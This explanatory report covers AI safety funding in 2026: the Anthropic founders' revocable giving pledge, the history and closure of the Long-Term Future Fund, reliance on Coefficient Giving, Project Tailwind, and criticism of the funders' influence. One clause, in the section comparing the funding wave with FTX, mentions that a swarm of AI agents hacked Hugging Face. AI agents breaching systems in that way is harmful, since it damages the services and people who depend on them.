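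The pledge's value changes from day to day. Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that it was worth nearly $80 billion in late October, at the last private share price. The shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, at $97.17 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), which would make the pledge worth about $131 billion. By the following Monday they had fallen to $87.64, and the pledge to about $118 billion. That $13 billion fall over two trading days was seven times what all AI safety donors are likely to give in 2026.

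The founders can also change their minds. Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the timing, amounts and recipients are all still open (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). The company has made a firmer commitment by putting 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion that Monday, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It also matches some employees' gifts by up to three to one (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders' pledges, the fund and the employees' gifts all depend on Anthropic's share price.

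### How far the comparison holds

The resemblance to 2022 is clearest in how people behave before the money arrives. *What if the third wave is a puddle* recalls that effective altruists spent much of the FTX period discussing "megaprojects" and what to do with a surplus of funds, very little of which materialised. It argues that growth will most likely be smaller than expected this time, and warns that organisations that hire ahead of the money will end up laying people off. One charity worker replied that donors had asked three times in six months whether the charity could take an extra $3–5 million immediately.

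Some funders are already spending more because they expect others to follow. Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to the charities GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, partly on that expectation, though it cautioned that future funding is "far from guaranteed". EA Funds, which runs several donor-supported funds, gave the same expectation as a reason for starting a new AI fund. This is less dangerous than what happened in 2022, because these funders are giving out money they already have. The risk comes when the grants end, because a group that doubles its staff on a two-year grant will need someone to renew it at the new size.

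FTX failed because Bankman-Fried had used its customers' money, and nobody alleges anything similar about the shares that AI donors hold. If those shares fell and a donor simply became less rich, there would be no bankrupt estate to ask for old grants back. Groups would lose money they had been promised but keep what they had been paid, so it would be worth asking for a grant up front even if the total were somewhat smaller.

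The field also has more donors than the Future Fund's grantees did, but having several donors can offer less protection than it seems to, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found with its cryptocurrency donors. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. The example is Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI called in after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune began with Facebook, so the argument fits the next wave of donors better than the grant that paid for Redwood's work, unless Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, is right about Moskovitz's exposure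 to AI.

Owners of publicly traded shares are better protected, since they can sell some and buy something safer. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell until spring 2027, and the largest holders will need longer. The founders' pledged shares and those of the Public Benefit Fund total about 2.2 billion, more than twice as many as Anthropic sold in its flotation, and selling that many quickly would push down the price. Most of the expected money will therefore remain in AI shares for several years.

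Chen has asked what the field would do if AI valuations fell by 80%. On Ransohoff's assumptions, new giving would drop from $37 billion a year to $7.4 billion. That is still four times the current total for AI safety, though most of it might go to other causes. A group that had stayed small could probably survive the drop, but one that had grown in anticipation of the larger sum would be in trouble, especially if its existing donors had lost money in the same crash.

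A crash might also slow AI down and so reduce the need for safety work. AI companies with less capital would buy fewer chips and train fewer large models, which would give safety researchers more time. They might also lay off staff, and groups that have struggled to match their salaries could hire more easily. How much the need for safety work would fall depends on the cause of the crash. If valuations fell because progress had stalled, the need might well fall too. But if they fell because cheaper rivals had destroyed the leading companies' profits, AI would go on improving and spreading while the donors who had made their money from it could give much less.

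## The Long-Term Future Fund and its successors: small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects, to protect humanity's long-term future. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, started the fund in 2017, and it closed in August 2026. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. At first AI was one of several risks it covered, but by the end most of its work concerned AI. Its money came from many individual donors and from Open Philanthropy, so it survived the collapse of FTX. But the collapse brought it more applicants when it was already slow to answer them.

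### How the managers chose grants

Nick Beckstead, who later led the FTX Future Fund, ran the first two rounds and gave mostly to established organisations. By November 2018 a new team had taken over, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. According to *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), the new managers made more grants, took more risks and explained their reasons more fully. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and let people apply at any time instead of in fixed rounds. *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime LTFF and EAIF only* invited requests for $1,000 to $500,000 and offered to keep grants anonymous.

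According to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the managers worked part-time, generally three to ten hours a week. Their main work was research, policy or running organisations. The fund's leaders designed it this way because they thought people who did such work themselves would be better at judging it.

*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) explains how the fund scored applications. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. This threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, so an application with scores of 4, 2 and 1, which average 2.3, would have passed only before the change. Managers scored precisely only when an application was close to the threshold, so a high score was not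 an estimate of how much good each dollar would do.

The managers could only recommend grants. The fund's parent charity then checked that each grant served its charitable purposes and that it could pay the recipient. This is harder when the recipient is an individual, because the charity must itself establish that the money will serve a charitable purpose and keep records to prove it. When it gives to another charity, it can largely rely on the recipient's own legal duties. The fund also had recipients in many countries, so it had to follow charity law in several of them.

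Individuals pay costs that an employer would normally cover. Habryka's rule of thumb was to offer 30% less than a company would pay, then add 20 to 40% for health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Under that rule, a researcher who could earn $200,000 at a company would receive between $168,000 and $196,000 a year.

### The April 2019 round

The fund opened applications for about a month in early 2019. It then received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two more weeks. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the managers' announcement of the results, recommends $923,150 for 23 recipients. The managers chose the recipients partly by voting independently and partly by discussing candidates until they agreed. Twenty of the grants, worth $673,150, were in the names of individuals. Habryka wrote most of the explanations for the grants and was open about his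 doubts.

| Grant | Amount | Habryka's main reason | Habryka's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, a doctoral student, to study how to limit an AI system's side effects | $30,000 | Turner had taught himself the mathematics and sought criticism early | The line of research seemed unlikely to solve the core problems |
| Copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* for mathematics olympiad contestants | $28,000 | The book had drawn many capable people into the field | He did not know the team |
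| Metaculus, a forecasting website | $70,000 | It helped people forecast important events | Nobody ran it full-time |
| A research camp in Madrid for newcomers to AI safety | $25,000 | Europe offered few ways into the field | A weak camp could set a poor standard for Europe |
| Self-study before a doctorate in machine learning | $10,000 | Newcomers benefit from time to think | He barely knew the applicant |
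| Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning | $150,000 | Its workshops had recruited and trained people | It might not repeat its past success |

Turner's grant shows that the managers could back a person without believing in the project. Habryka thought that measuring an AI system's impact on the world was very unlikely to lead to much progress, but he wanted to reward the way Turner worked. He said he would probably have refused the grant without endorsements from researchers he trusted.

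Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended three grants of $30,000 for theoretical research on AI safety. One recipient had co-founded a software company with Zhu, who disclosed the connection. Zhu wrote that each applicant's research looked promising and that talking to the applicant was a good way to learn about AI safety. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to judge the results.

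Some readers criticised these choices in the comments, arguing that managers should not decide on grants to their friends and that the fund should not pay to print a book that had never had a professional editor. They also thought a $20,000 grant for a former instructor recovering from burnout should have come from a different fund. Others disagreed with some of the grants but praised the managers for explaining their decisions in such detail.

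EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) gives the final payout as $875,150 to 21 recipients, two fewer recipients and $48,000 less than the managers had recommended. If the other grants went ahead unchanged, the two missing grants must be the one for the books and one of the two $20,000 grants, since no other pair on the list totals $48,000.

### What became of the early grants

The most systematic evidence on results comes from Sempere, who in 2021 looked at grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Recipients by then had at least two years to produce something.

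| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40%. The rate in the table is slightly higher, as 11 of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear grants succeeded, the share of grants would rise to 74%.

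Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, was one of the successes. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. But Sempere could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for generally did considerably better than those new to it.

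This is weak evidence. Sempere graded the grants alone, mostly from brief web searches, and left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest. Some recipients who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished work. The grades also depend on what Sempere expected of each grant, so a modest project could score well and an ambitious one badly. Sempere did not compare recipients with similar people the fund turned down, some of whom may have found other money and done the same work. The grants covered everything the fund supported, including a community centre in Moscow, so the results show little about AI researchers in particular.

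Later evidence comes mainly from the fund's managers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list four more grants to Turner after 2019, the last for $220,000 to fund a year's research, plus $115,411 for a team he led. Habryka still disagreed with the direction of the research, but said the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best of recent years, because the work had shown that Habryka was at least partly wrong. In 2022 the fund gave $200,000 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. A year later, Zhang still thought the team was strong but had become more confused about how much the grant had achieved. One of the founders, Austin Chen, later co-founded Manifund.

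Linch and calebp (2023) reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the fund was working with outside investigators to evaluate its past grants and learn which kinds had done the most good. (On the forum, Linchuan Zhang posts as Linch, Caleb Parikh as calebp and Asya Bergal as abergal.) Until someone tracks a large group of funded and rejected applicants, it will be hard to know whether the fund's grants caused its successes or the fund was good at picking people who would have succeeded anyway.

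### Slow replies and missing reports

The fund grew quickly under Bergal. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth $1.3 million. In about five months to April 2021 it gave $1.65 million, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth $9.1 million. It accepted 37% of applicants from January 2022 to April 2023, whereas the Future Fund's open call funded 4%.

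The part-time managers could not keep up. By 2023, most applications went to only one manager each, with Bergal as a second check. Managers often left to concentrate on their main jobs. Bergal thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

Half of applicants from January 2022 to April 2023 heard back within 29 days, but some waited much longer, and the average across all applications was 54 days. That is almost a third of the period a six-month stipend covers. Applicants could not plan around the delay, because the fund still promised on the website to answer within eight weeks, and typically four. One forum user argued that it is worse to be promised an answer in 30 days and get it in 35 than to be promised one in 90 and get it in 85.

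The most detailed complaint came from an applicant to a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which promised a decision in a month. After three months the applicant understood that the grant had been approved, but learned a month later that it had not. Almost five months after applying, the applicant was still waiting, had paused other projects, and reported losing money and harm to their reputation and mental health. This is one person's account of a different fund, but both funds were part of the same organisation and relied on part-time managers.

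Critics thought a fund that could not answer on time should not be the field's alternative to Open Philanthropy. In *How is the search going for the new LTFF chair?*, Linch called the delays "obviously very bad" and much of the criticism fair. Parikh disagreed, having heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An experienced fundraiser guessed that traditional foundations take three to six months on average. That comparison slightly favours the fund, because an established charity can usually wait several months for an answer, while a person between jobs may have to take other work.

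Time pressure also affected who got money. A former manager wrote that managers relied on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they had heard of were much more likely to succeed. The fund found it easy to support effective altruists and often missed promising people from outside the movement. It also made few large grants to ambitious new organisations, because such grants took longest to assess.

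Reporting on the grants got worse too. In 2019 Habryka had written long explanations of his decisions, partly because funders gave applicants so little feedback, and he hoped they would help others understand his future decisions. Bergal stopped requiring such reports after the one for 2021 because she preferred that managers spend their time making grants, and the fund published a database instead. It also let recipients stay out of public reports, and 52 of the 327 it paid between January 2022 and April 2023 did so. Manifund notes that the last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024. Later applicants had little information about what the managers wanted, and donors had no report on the fund's sharp decline the following year.

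### The shortage of 2023

In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40 to 45% of the fund's money. The fund and Open Philanthropy then decided to separate. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, planned to step down as chair, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The managers wanted the fund to be independent partly so that small projects could disagree with Open Philanthropy without hurting their chances of funding.

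The timing was bad, because FTX had collapsed and many donors had lost money on technology shares and cryptocurrency. In July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, enough for about a month of grants. Linch and calebp calculated that it needed $6.2 million for the next six months, including $200,000 for running costs. They expected about $700,000 in donations, which the match would turn into $2.1 million, leaving the fund $4.1 million short.

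Before the appeal began, the fund put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed its threshold, and by August it had raised the threshold to 2.9. To show donors what different amounts would fund, Zhang and Parikh invented grants based on real applications. With $1 million for six months, the fund might still pay $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning to spend a year studying the inner workings of AI models. It would need about $5 million before it could also give a recent master's graduate $75,000 for nine months' work with a senior researcher on safety tests. It might pay $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers thought unimportant only if it had $10 million.

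By mid-September donors had given or promised about $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million with the match. This was a little over half of what the fund had wanted to spend, but Zhang no longer considered it very short of money for that period.

That October, *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023) offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year for a chair who would help the fund give away $5–15 million annually. In December 2025 a reader asked under the advertisement what had become of the search. According to Manifund, the fund had been making 100 to 200 grants a year, worth around $5–6 million in total, but in 2025 it made only 20, worth $1.2 million. A year earlier, *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* had argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year, since $1 million paid for only about ten years of one person's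 work. It also described a full replacement for the fund as unlikely, because proposed alternatives tended to fail quickly or do less than their founders had planned.

### Why the fund closed

Parikh, who led the fund by the end, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The grants that most excited him were often the ones that created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some were for individuals or for-profit companies, and others paid for work close to policy and advocacy, where the law restricts what charities can do. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh found himself considering only what the charity could comfortably handle. He thought its caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it. The burden is probably heaviest on the smallest grants, because a $5,000 stipend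 can need many of the same checks as a $150,000 grant.

The managers also had other work they thought more useful. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons. Unlike Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, Parikh did not believe that a shortage of people to assess applications was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He cared more about noticing important ideas that others had overlooked, and thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do so because they spent too little time on research or building organisations. But he accepted that small grants in particular need people who can give them steady attention.

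When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026 several funders ran large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, so applicants had other options.

These reasons explain why the managers left better than they explain why the fund had nearly stopped giving more than a year earlier. The managers' competing work is the most likely link, since a fund that depends on a few hours a week from busy people can start giving less long before anyone decides to close it.

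The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers gave about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects. They planned to spend most of that $2.8 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Because Habryka was a manager of the old fund and the founder of Lightcone Commons, Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees on the old fund's contribution. One reader replied that bias mattered more than the fees, because in such a small field much of the money would probably go to the managers' friends and former colleagues.

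### What replaced it

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation. The former manager who complained about personal networks had recommended a similar change in 2023, when he or she argued that the old fund should hire people with more time even if they had less expertise. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants to individuals and new projects are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Anyone can apply at any time. The fund covers work on biological and nuclear risks only where AI is involved.

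Parikh advises the new fund but did not want it to keep the old name, because he thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of the people who had run it. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) takes the same view. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had recommended the old fund but will not recommend the new one before evaluating it in early 2027. On 1 November 2026 the public database showed no grants from the new fund, but the database did not yet cover the months since the launch. The fund has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of the year. At the old fund's average grant of $43,000, its starting money would pay for about 21 grants.

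BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year, while the old fund made about 820 in nine years. BlueDot's grants totalled only $9.15 million because most were tiny. In September BlueDot also took over Coefficient Giving's programme for career development and transitions, with a grant from Coefficient to support it.

| | Long-Term Future Fund, year to March 2023 | Transformative AI Fund | BlueDot rapid grants | BlueDot career transition grants |
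|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants made | 263 | None public yet | 1,181 | 95 |
| Size | $35,000 on average | $10,000–$150,000 typically | About $3,000 on average | About $59,000 on average |
| Time to decide | About a month (median) | 6–8 weeks (stated) | 5 days on average | 12 days on average |

BlueDot's figures include biosecurity, and its count of career transition grants is higher than the 84 on the programme's own page. Its rapid grants pay up to $20,000 for projects, events and travel. The application form takes about 15 minutes to fill in, or 45 for a career transition grant. Applicants to both programmes get an answer much faster than they did from the old fund, though rapid grants are also small enough that a bad one wastes little money.

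Neither programme is designed for an established researcher who wants a year's pay to continue independent work, as Turner did in 2023. Rapid grants are too small, and career transition grants are for people moving into the field. A grant as large as Turner's last one would use almost a quarter of the Transformative AI Fund's starting money. Such a researcher can also try Lightcone Commons, Manifund or the GTR AI Safety Fund. The GTR fund, which is German and opened in September 2026, accepts individuals at any career stage and aims to respond within 21 days.

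BlueDot also depends more on Coefficient, the field's largest funder, than the old fund's managers had hoped their fund would. Coefficient is a major backer of BlueDot and now sends it people who would once have applied to Coefficient directly. A newcomer whom BlueDot rejects can still apply to other funders, but no longer to Coefficient's own career programme.

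## Coefficient Giving: when one funder supplies most of the money

Coefficient Giving advises wealthy donors on where to give, and it directs more money to AI safety than all the other funders on Manifund's list combined. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money. It supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and by Manifund's count 43 of its 217 staff work on grants in AI teams. In 2025 it listed 232 grants from its two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks. These grants averaged about $1.8 million, roughly forty times the average at the Long-Term Future Fund.

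### From first enquiry to renewal

Most grants start with Coefficient's own staff, who look for people to fund instead of waiting for applications. One team plans for the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years, and the other teams each cover a theme. Grantmakers also urge groups they trust to ask for more money, particularly for computing and for salaries that can compete with AI companies' pay. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes the vetting as a mix of quantitative models and qualitative judgement. Since 2012, staff have formally investigated more than 5,000 grants across all causes.

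Groups can apply to Coefficient's open calls without being invited. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient offered $40 million across 21 research areas in a 2025 call for technical research and promised to answer first enquiries within two weeks. Applicants to its AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, began with an expression of interest that took less than an hour to write. They could usually expect an answer in about three weeks, with little feedback. Grants typically ran for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and groups could ask for general support. Coefficient funds training programmes, events and media projects through a separate call, *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, which is open all year to both individuals and organisations.

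Once a proposal looks promising, one grantmaker investigates it. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. It shortened its investigations in 2026. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. By contrast, the 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took one employee about 100 hours.

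Coefficient may renew or enlarge a grant if the work goes well. It tends to give longer and larger grants to groups it knows. For example, it gave BlueDot Impact three years of general support, and in 2026 its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. A newer group on a one-year grant has to start justifying its funding again within months.

### How much of the money is Coefficient's

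| Year and assumption | Coefficient ($m) | All listed funders ($m) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 409 | 566 | 72% |
| 2026, as expected | 1,000 | 1,852 | 54% |
| 2026, if $150m of Coefficient's money goes to biosecurity | 850 | 1,702 | 50% |
| 2026, if the other funders give half of what Manifund expects | 1,000 | 1,426 | 70% |

Coefficient's share of funding is falling even though its giving has more than doubled, because the other funders expect to give over five times as much as in 2025. More than half of that expected growth comes from the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, whose figures are both uncertain. If the new money is slow to arrive, funding will be almost as concentrated as before.

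The table has a third row because Manifund labels Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, a category that also includes engineered pandemics. Coefficient says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion to the same work by the end of the year, not counting its biosecurity grants. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. If Coefficient's account is right, 54% is a fair estimate or slightly low.

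### What dependence does to a small group

A group that gets 90% of its income from Coefficient and holds six months' spending in reserve would run out of money in less than seven months if Coefficient declined to renew. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round took over five months from its deadline to its results. If a similar round were open, the group would have about six weeks to apply in order to get a result before its money ran out. A group with the same reserves that got 60% of its income from Coefficient, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected to in 2020, would have ten months.

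A refusal can also hurt a group's chances elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Those funders will hear what its staff think of a group. Donors who take no advice from Coefficient may still ask why the best-informed funder said no, so a group can be refused by five funders when only one has examined its plans. The first refusal may have had little to do with quality, since the work may have fallen outside a call for proposals, or nobody may have had time to look at it.

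Getting a Coefficient grant causes a different problem, since other donors may assume the group has all the money it needs. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects seeking money, says that outsiders can't tell a fully funded project from one that needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. It describes established funders as well suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people they already know. Smaller and newer projects often fall below their threshold or outside their networks.

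Funding also affects what people choose to study, since a researcher who needs a salary next year has good reason to pick something from a funder's list of 21 research areas. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wished that AI safety researchers were much more ambitious and blamed hiring and funding incentives. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, disagreed in part. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its ambitious theoretical work, but he thought ambition had made research on the inner workings of AI models substantially worse. He could not think of ambitious directions that he wished had stronger incentives.

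Braun did not single out Coefficient, and nobody has measured how far Coefficient's preferences change what people work on. It has made at least one large exception to them, giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute nearly $15 million for work that most of Coefficient's advisers doubted. Still, applicants cannot plan on being an exception, so occasional exceptions do not have the same effect as several funders with different tastes.

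### The areas Good Ventures left in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy's staff had supported. These included research on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and support for organisations serving the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum, lost its largest funder.

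Coefficient's staff recommend grants, but the donors decide what they are willing to fund, and outsiders can't always tell which of them ruled out an area. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser once tried to clear up misconceptions about which AI work Open Philanthropy funded. A reader noticed that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures, and wrote that if Open Philanthropy could recommend right-of-centre US policy work to Good Ventures, it was surprising that he hadn't said so.

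A grantee can improve a weak proposal, but it can do little if a donor stops funding its field. Other funders support some of the work that the donor dropped. Macroscopic, for example, funds work on AI welfare, but it finds most of its grantees itself and does not answer most of the proposals it receives.

### Expertise, longer grants and other donors

The best argument for a dominant funder is that its staff can develop expertise in the subject. Muehlhauser claims that Coefficient's staff have more experience of AI safety grantmaking than anyone else. They have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, have seen the results, and grantees tell them things that outsiders don't hear. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, who each work on it for a few hours a week, could not have built up that knowledge. But outsiders cannot check judgements based on private information.

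The expertise is also in short supply. In May 2026 Coefficient extended the deadline for a round of grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. In September it still described staff time as the main limit on its work and particularly wanted experienced people who could set strategy.

Multi-year grants protect a group from sudden refusals, but they also let it grow to a size that only Coefficient can sustain. Redwood's new grant is worth at least $35 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the largest funder that takes general applications, expects to give $64 million in total in 2026. If Coefficient stopped funding Redwood, no funder of that kind could replace the full amount. A three-person group is easier for other funders to take on, though it is less likely to get a multi-year grant.

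Coefficient is also recruiting new donors, and asks for contributions of more than $250,000 a year. In October it appointed Joe Huston to lead the expansion of its advice to major philanthropists. These donors would make a group safer if Moskovitz lost money or changed his mind. They would protect it less well against a mistake by Coefficient's staff, because they would be acting on the same advice. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants, for which other people assess the applicants. A group that Coefficient has misjudged gains more from this arrangement than from Coefficient's new donors.

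### Project Tailwind

On 9 September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. It offers funding in three tiers.

| Tier | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Developing an idea, testing it and building a team |
| Seed | $2–20 million | 18–36 months | Launching an organisation and expanding it |
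| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not stated | A new organisation with an exceptional team, or growth for one with a strong record |

The $160 million grant that Coefficient had already made to Resolution is the size of a top-tier grant, but the bottom tier matters to most small groups. Three researchers spending $32,100 a month, as in the earlier example, would use up $200,000 in just over six months. They would need at least $289,000 to cover the shortest period in the table.

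Founders first send an expression of interest. Software discards submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. Staff invite promising candidates to submit a proposal and then to a short pitch meeting, though especially strong candidates can skip the proposal. In its answers to founders' questions, Coefficient says it aims to decide and pay soon after the meeting. It does not expect to reply to everyone.

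Founders need no legal entity for a pre-seed grant, but for a seed grant they must have one, set one up quickly or find a fiscal sponsor. Coefficient will consider public-benefit corporations (companies whose legal purpose includes a social aim) but does not expect to fund other for-profit structures. A founder whose idea is going well can apply for the next tier after three months, while most of the first grant is still unspent, which makes a short pre-seed grant less risky.

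Coefficient publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see, but takes other ideas too. It is also recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty to people who refer successful founders, and holding pitch days with other organisations. It advises that some would-be founders would do better to start a team inside an organisation that already has the expertise and reputation they need.

### Founders or money

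Tailwind assumes that money is no longer the field's scarcest resource. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries whose failures can do serious harm. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. Until recently AI had nothing similar. Coefficient believes too few capable people are trying to build such institutions. It thinks many of the people who could build them are employed by AI companies, so it tells founders to pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries.

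Coefficient also values a dollar that reaches a group today above one that arrives later, because organisations take time to grow. An organisation cannot hire fifty good people in a month, however much money it has. If large new donors appear in two years, they will need organisations that can spend their money well, and those organisations must start growing now. Coefficient's main donors have plenty left to give. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that sum for global health and explained that Good Ventures was speeding up its giving overall.

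Money is still scarce for very small projects, though. In grantmaking.ai's $1 million round, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications but only 33 projects were funded, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Funding another 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost around $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. A reviewer's endorsement is weak evidence that a project deserves money, and some of the 58 may have found it elsewhere. But these applicants already had plans and lacked a funder willing to pay for projects this small.

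So there may be too few founders for $20 million grants, while people seeking $30,000 struggle to get funded. Coefficient has reason to concentrate on large grants because its staff time is limited and they take less of it per dollar. Doing so leaves the smallest applicants to rely on BlueDot, Manifund and the other open funders, which together have far less money.

When Caleb Parikh closed the Long-Term Future Fund, he argued that judgement was a larger limit than hours of assessment. If he is right, hiring twenty more grantmakers who think like the present ones would mostly get the same kinds of project funded faster. Muehlhauser could answer that good grantmakers also find founders and help create organisations, which takes a lot of time. Both may be right about different grants. More staff would help an obviously good project that is stuck in a queue, but not a strange one that all of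 them underrate. Tailwind accepts ideas that are not on its list, but the people who wrote the list still decide which of those ideas to fund.

### The political criticism

Concentrated funding has also become a political issue. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI, many of which want strict regulation or a halt to development. She traces much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She estimates that they have given more than $1 billion, and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source. She considers the result "top down" rather than a grassroots movement.

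In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed "propaganda money" for the difference.

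Weiss-Blatt's description of the funding is largely right. Her total is plausible, since Manifund's database had recorded $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026, and Coefficient's 72% share of the 2025 money supports her point about concentration. Sacks's conclusion does not follow from her description, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and economic prospects, and comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a few donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the harms these donors emphasise. He also argued that rich people's belief in a risk is no evidence against it. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and saw enormous potential in AI.

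Later versions of the charge use bigger numbers. In 2026 the New York Post covered a report by the Bull Moose Project that put Coefficient at the centre of a donor network which had already spent $5.9 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, quoted the article and called it deceptive. Manifund's database records only $3.5 billion for more than 800 AI safety funders since 2007. Unless that database has missed a great deal, the $5.9 billion must include money for other causes.

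A narrower criticism, which is harder to dismiss, concerns the independence of AI evaluators. Twelve organisations that test AI systems or study how to do so belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which in 2026 called on AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members share staff, advisers and funders linked to effective altruism. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of one member, METR, and was a founding adviser to another, Transluce. The head of Guidelight, also a member, used to work at OpenAI and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy.

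None of this proves that any evaluator has softened or exaggerated a finding. In a young field, the few people with the right experience tend to know each other. But an evaluator that refuses money from AI companies, as METR does, has few other donors to turn to. If several evaluators depend on the same ones, their agreement on a disputed question is weaker evidence than it appears.

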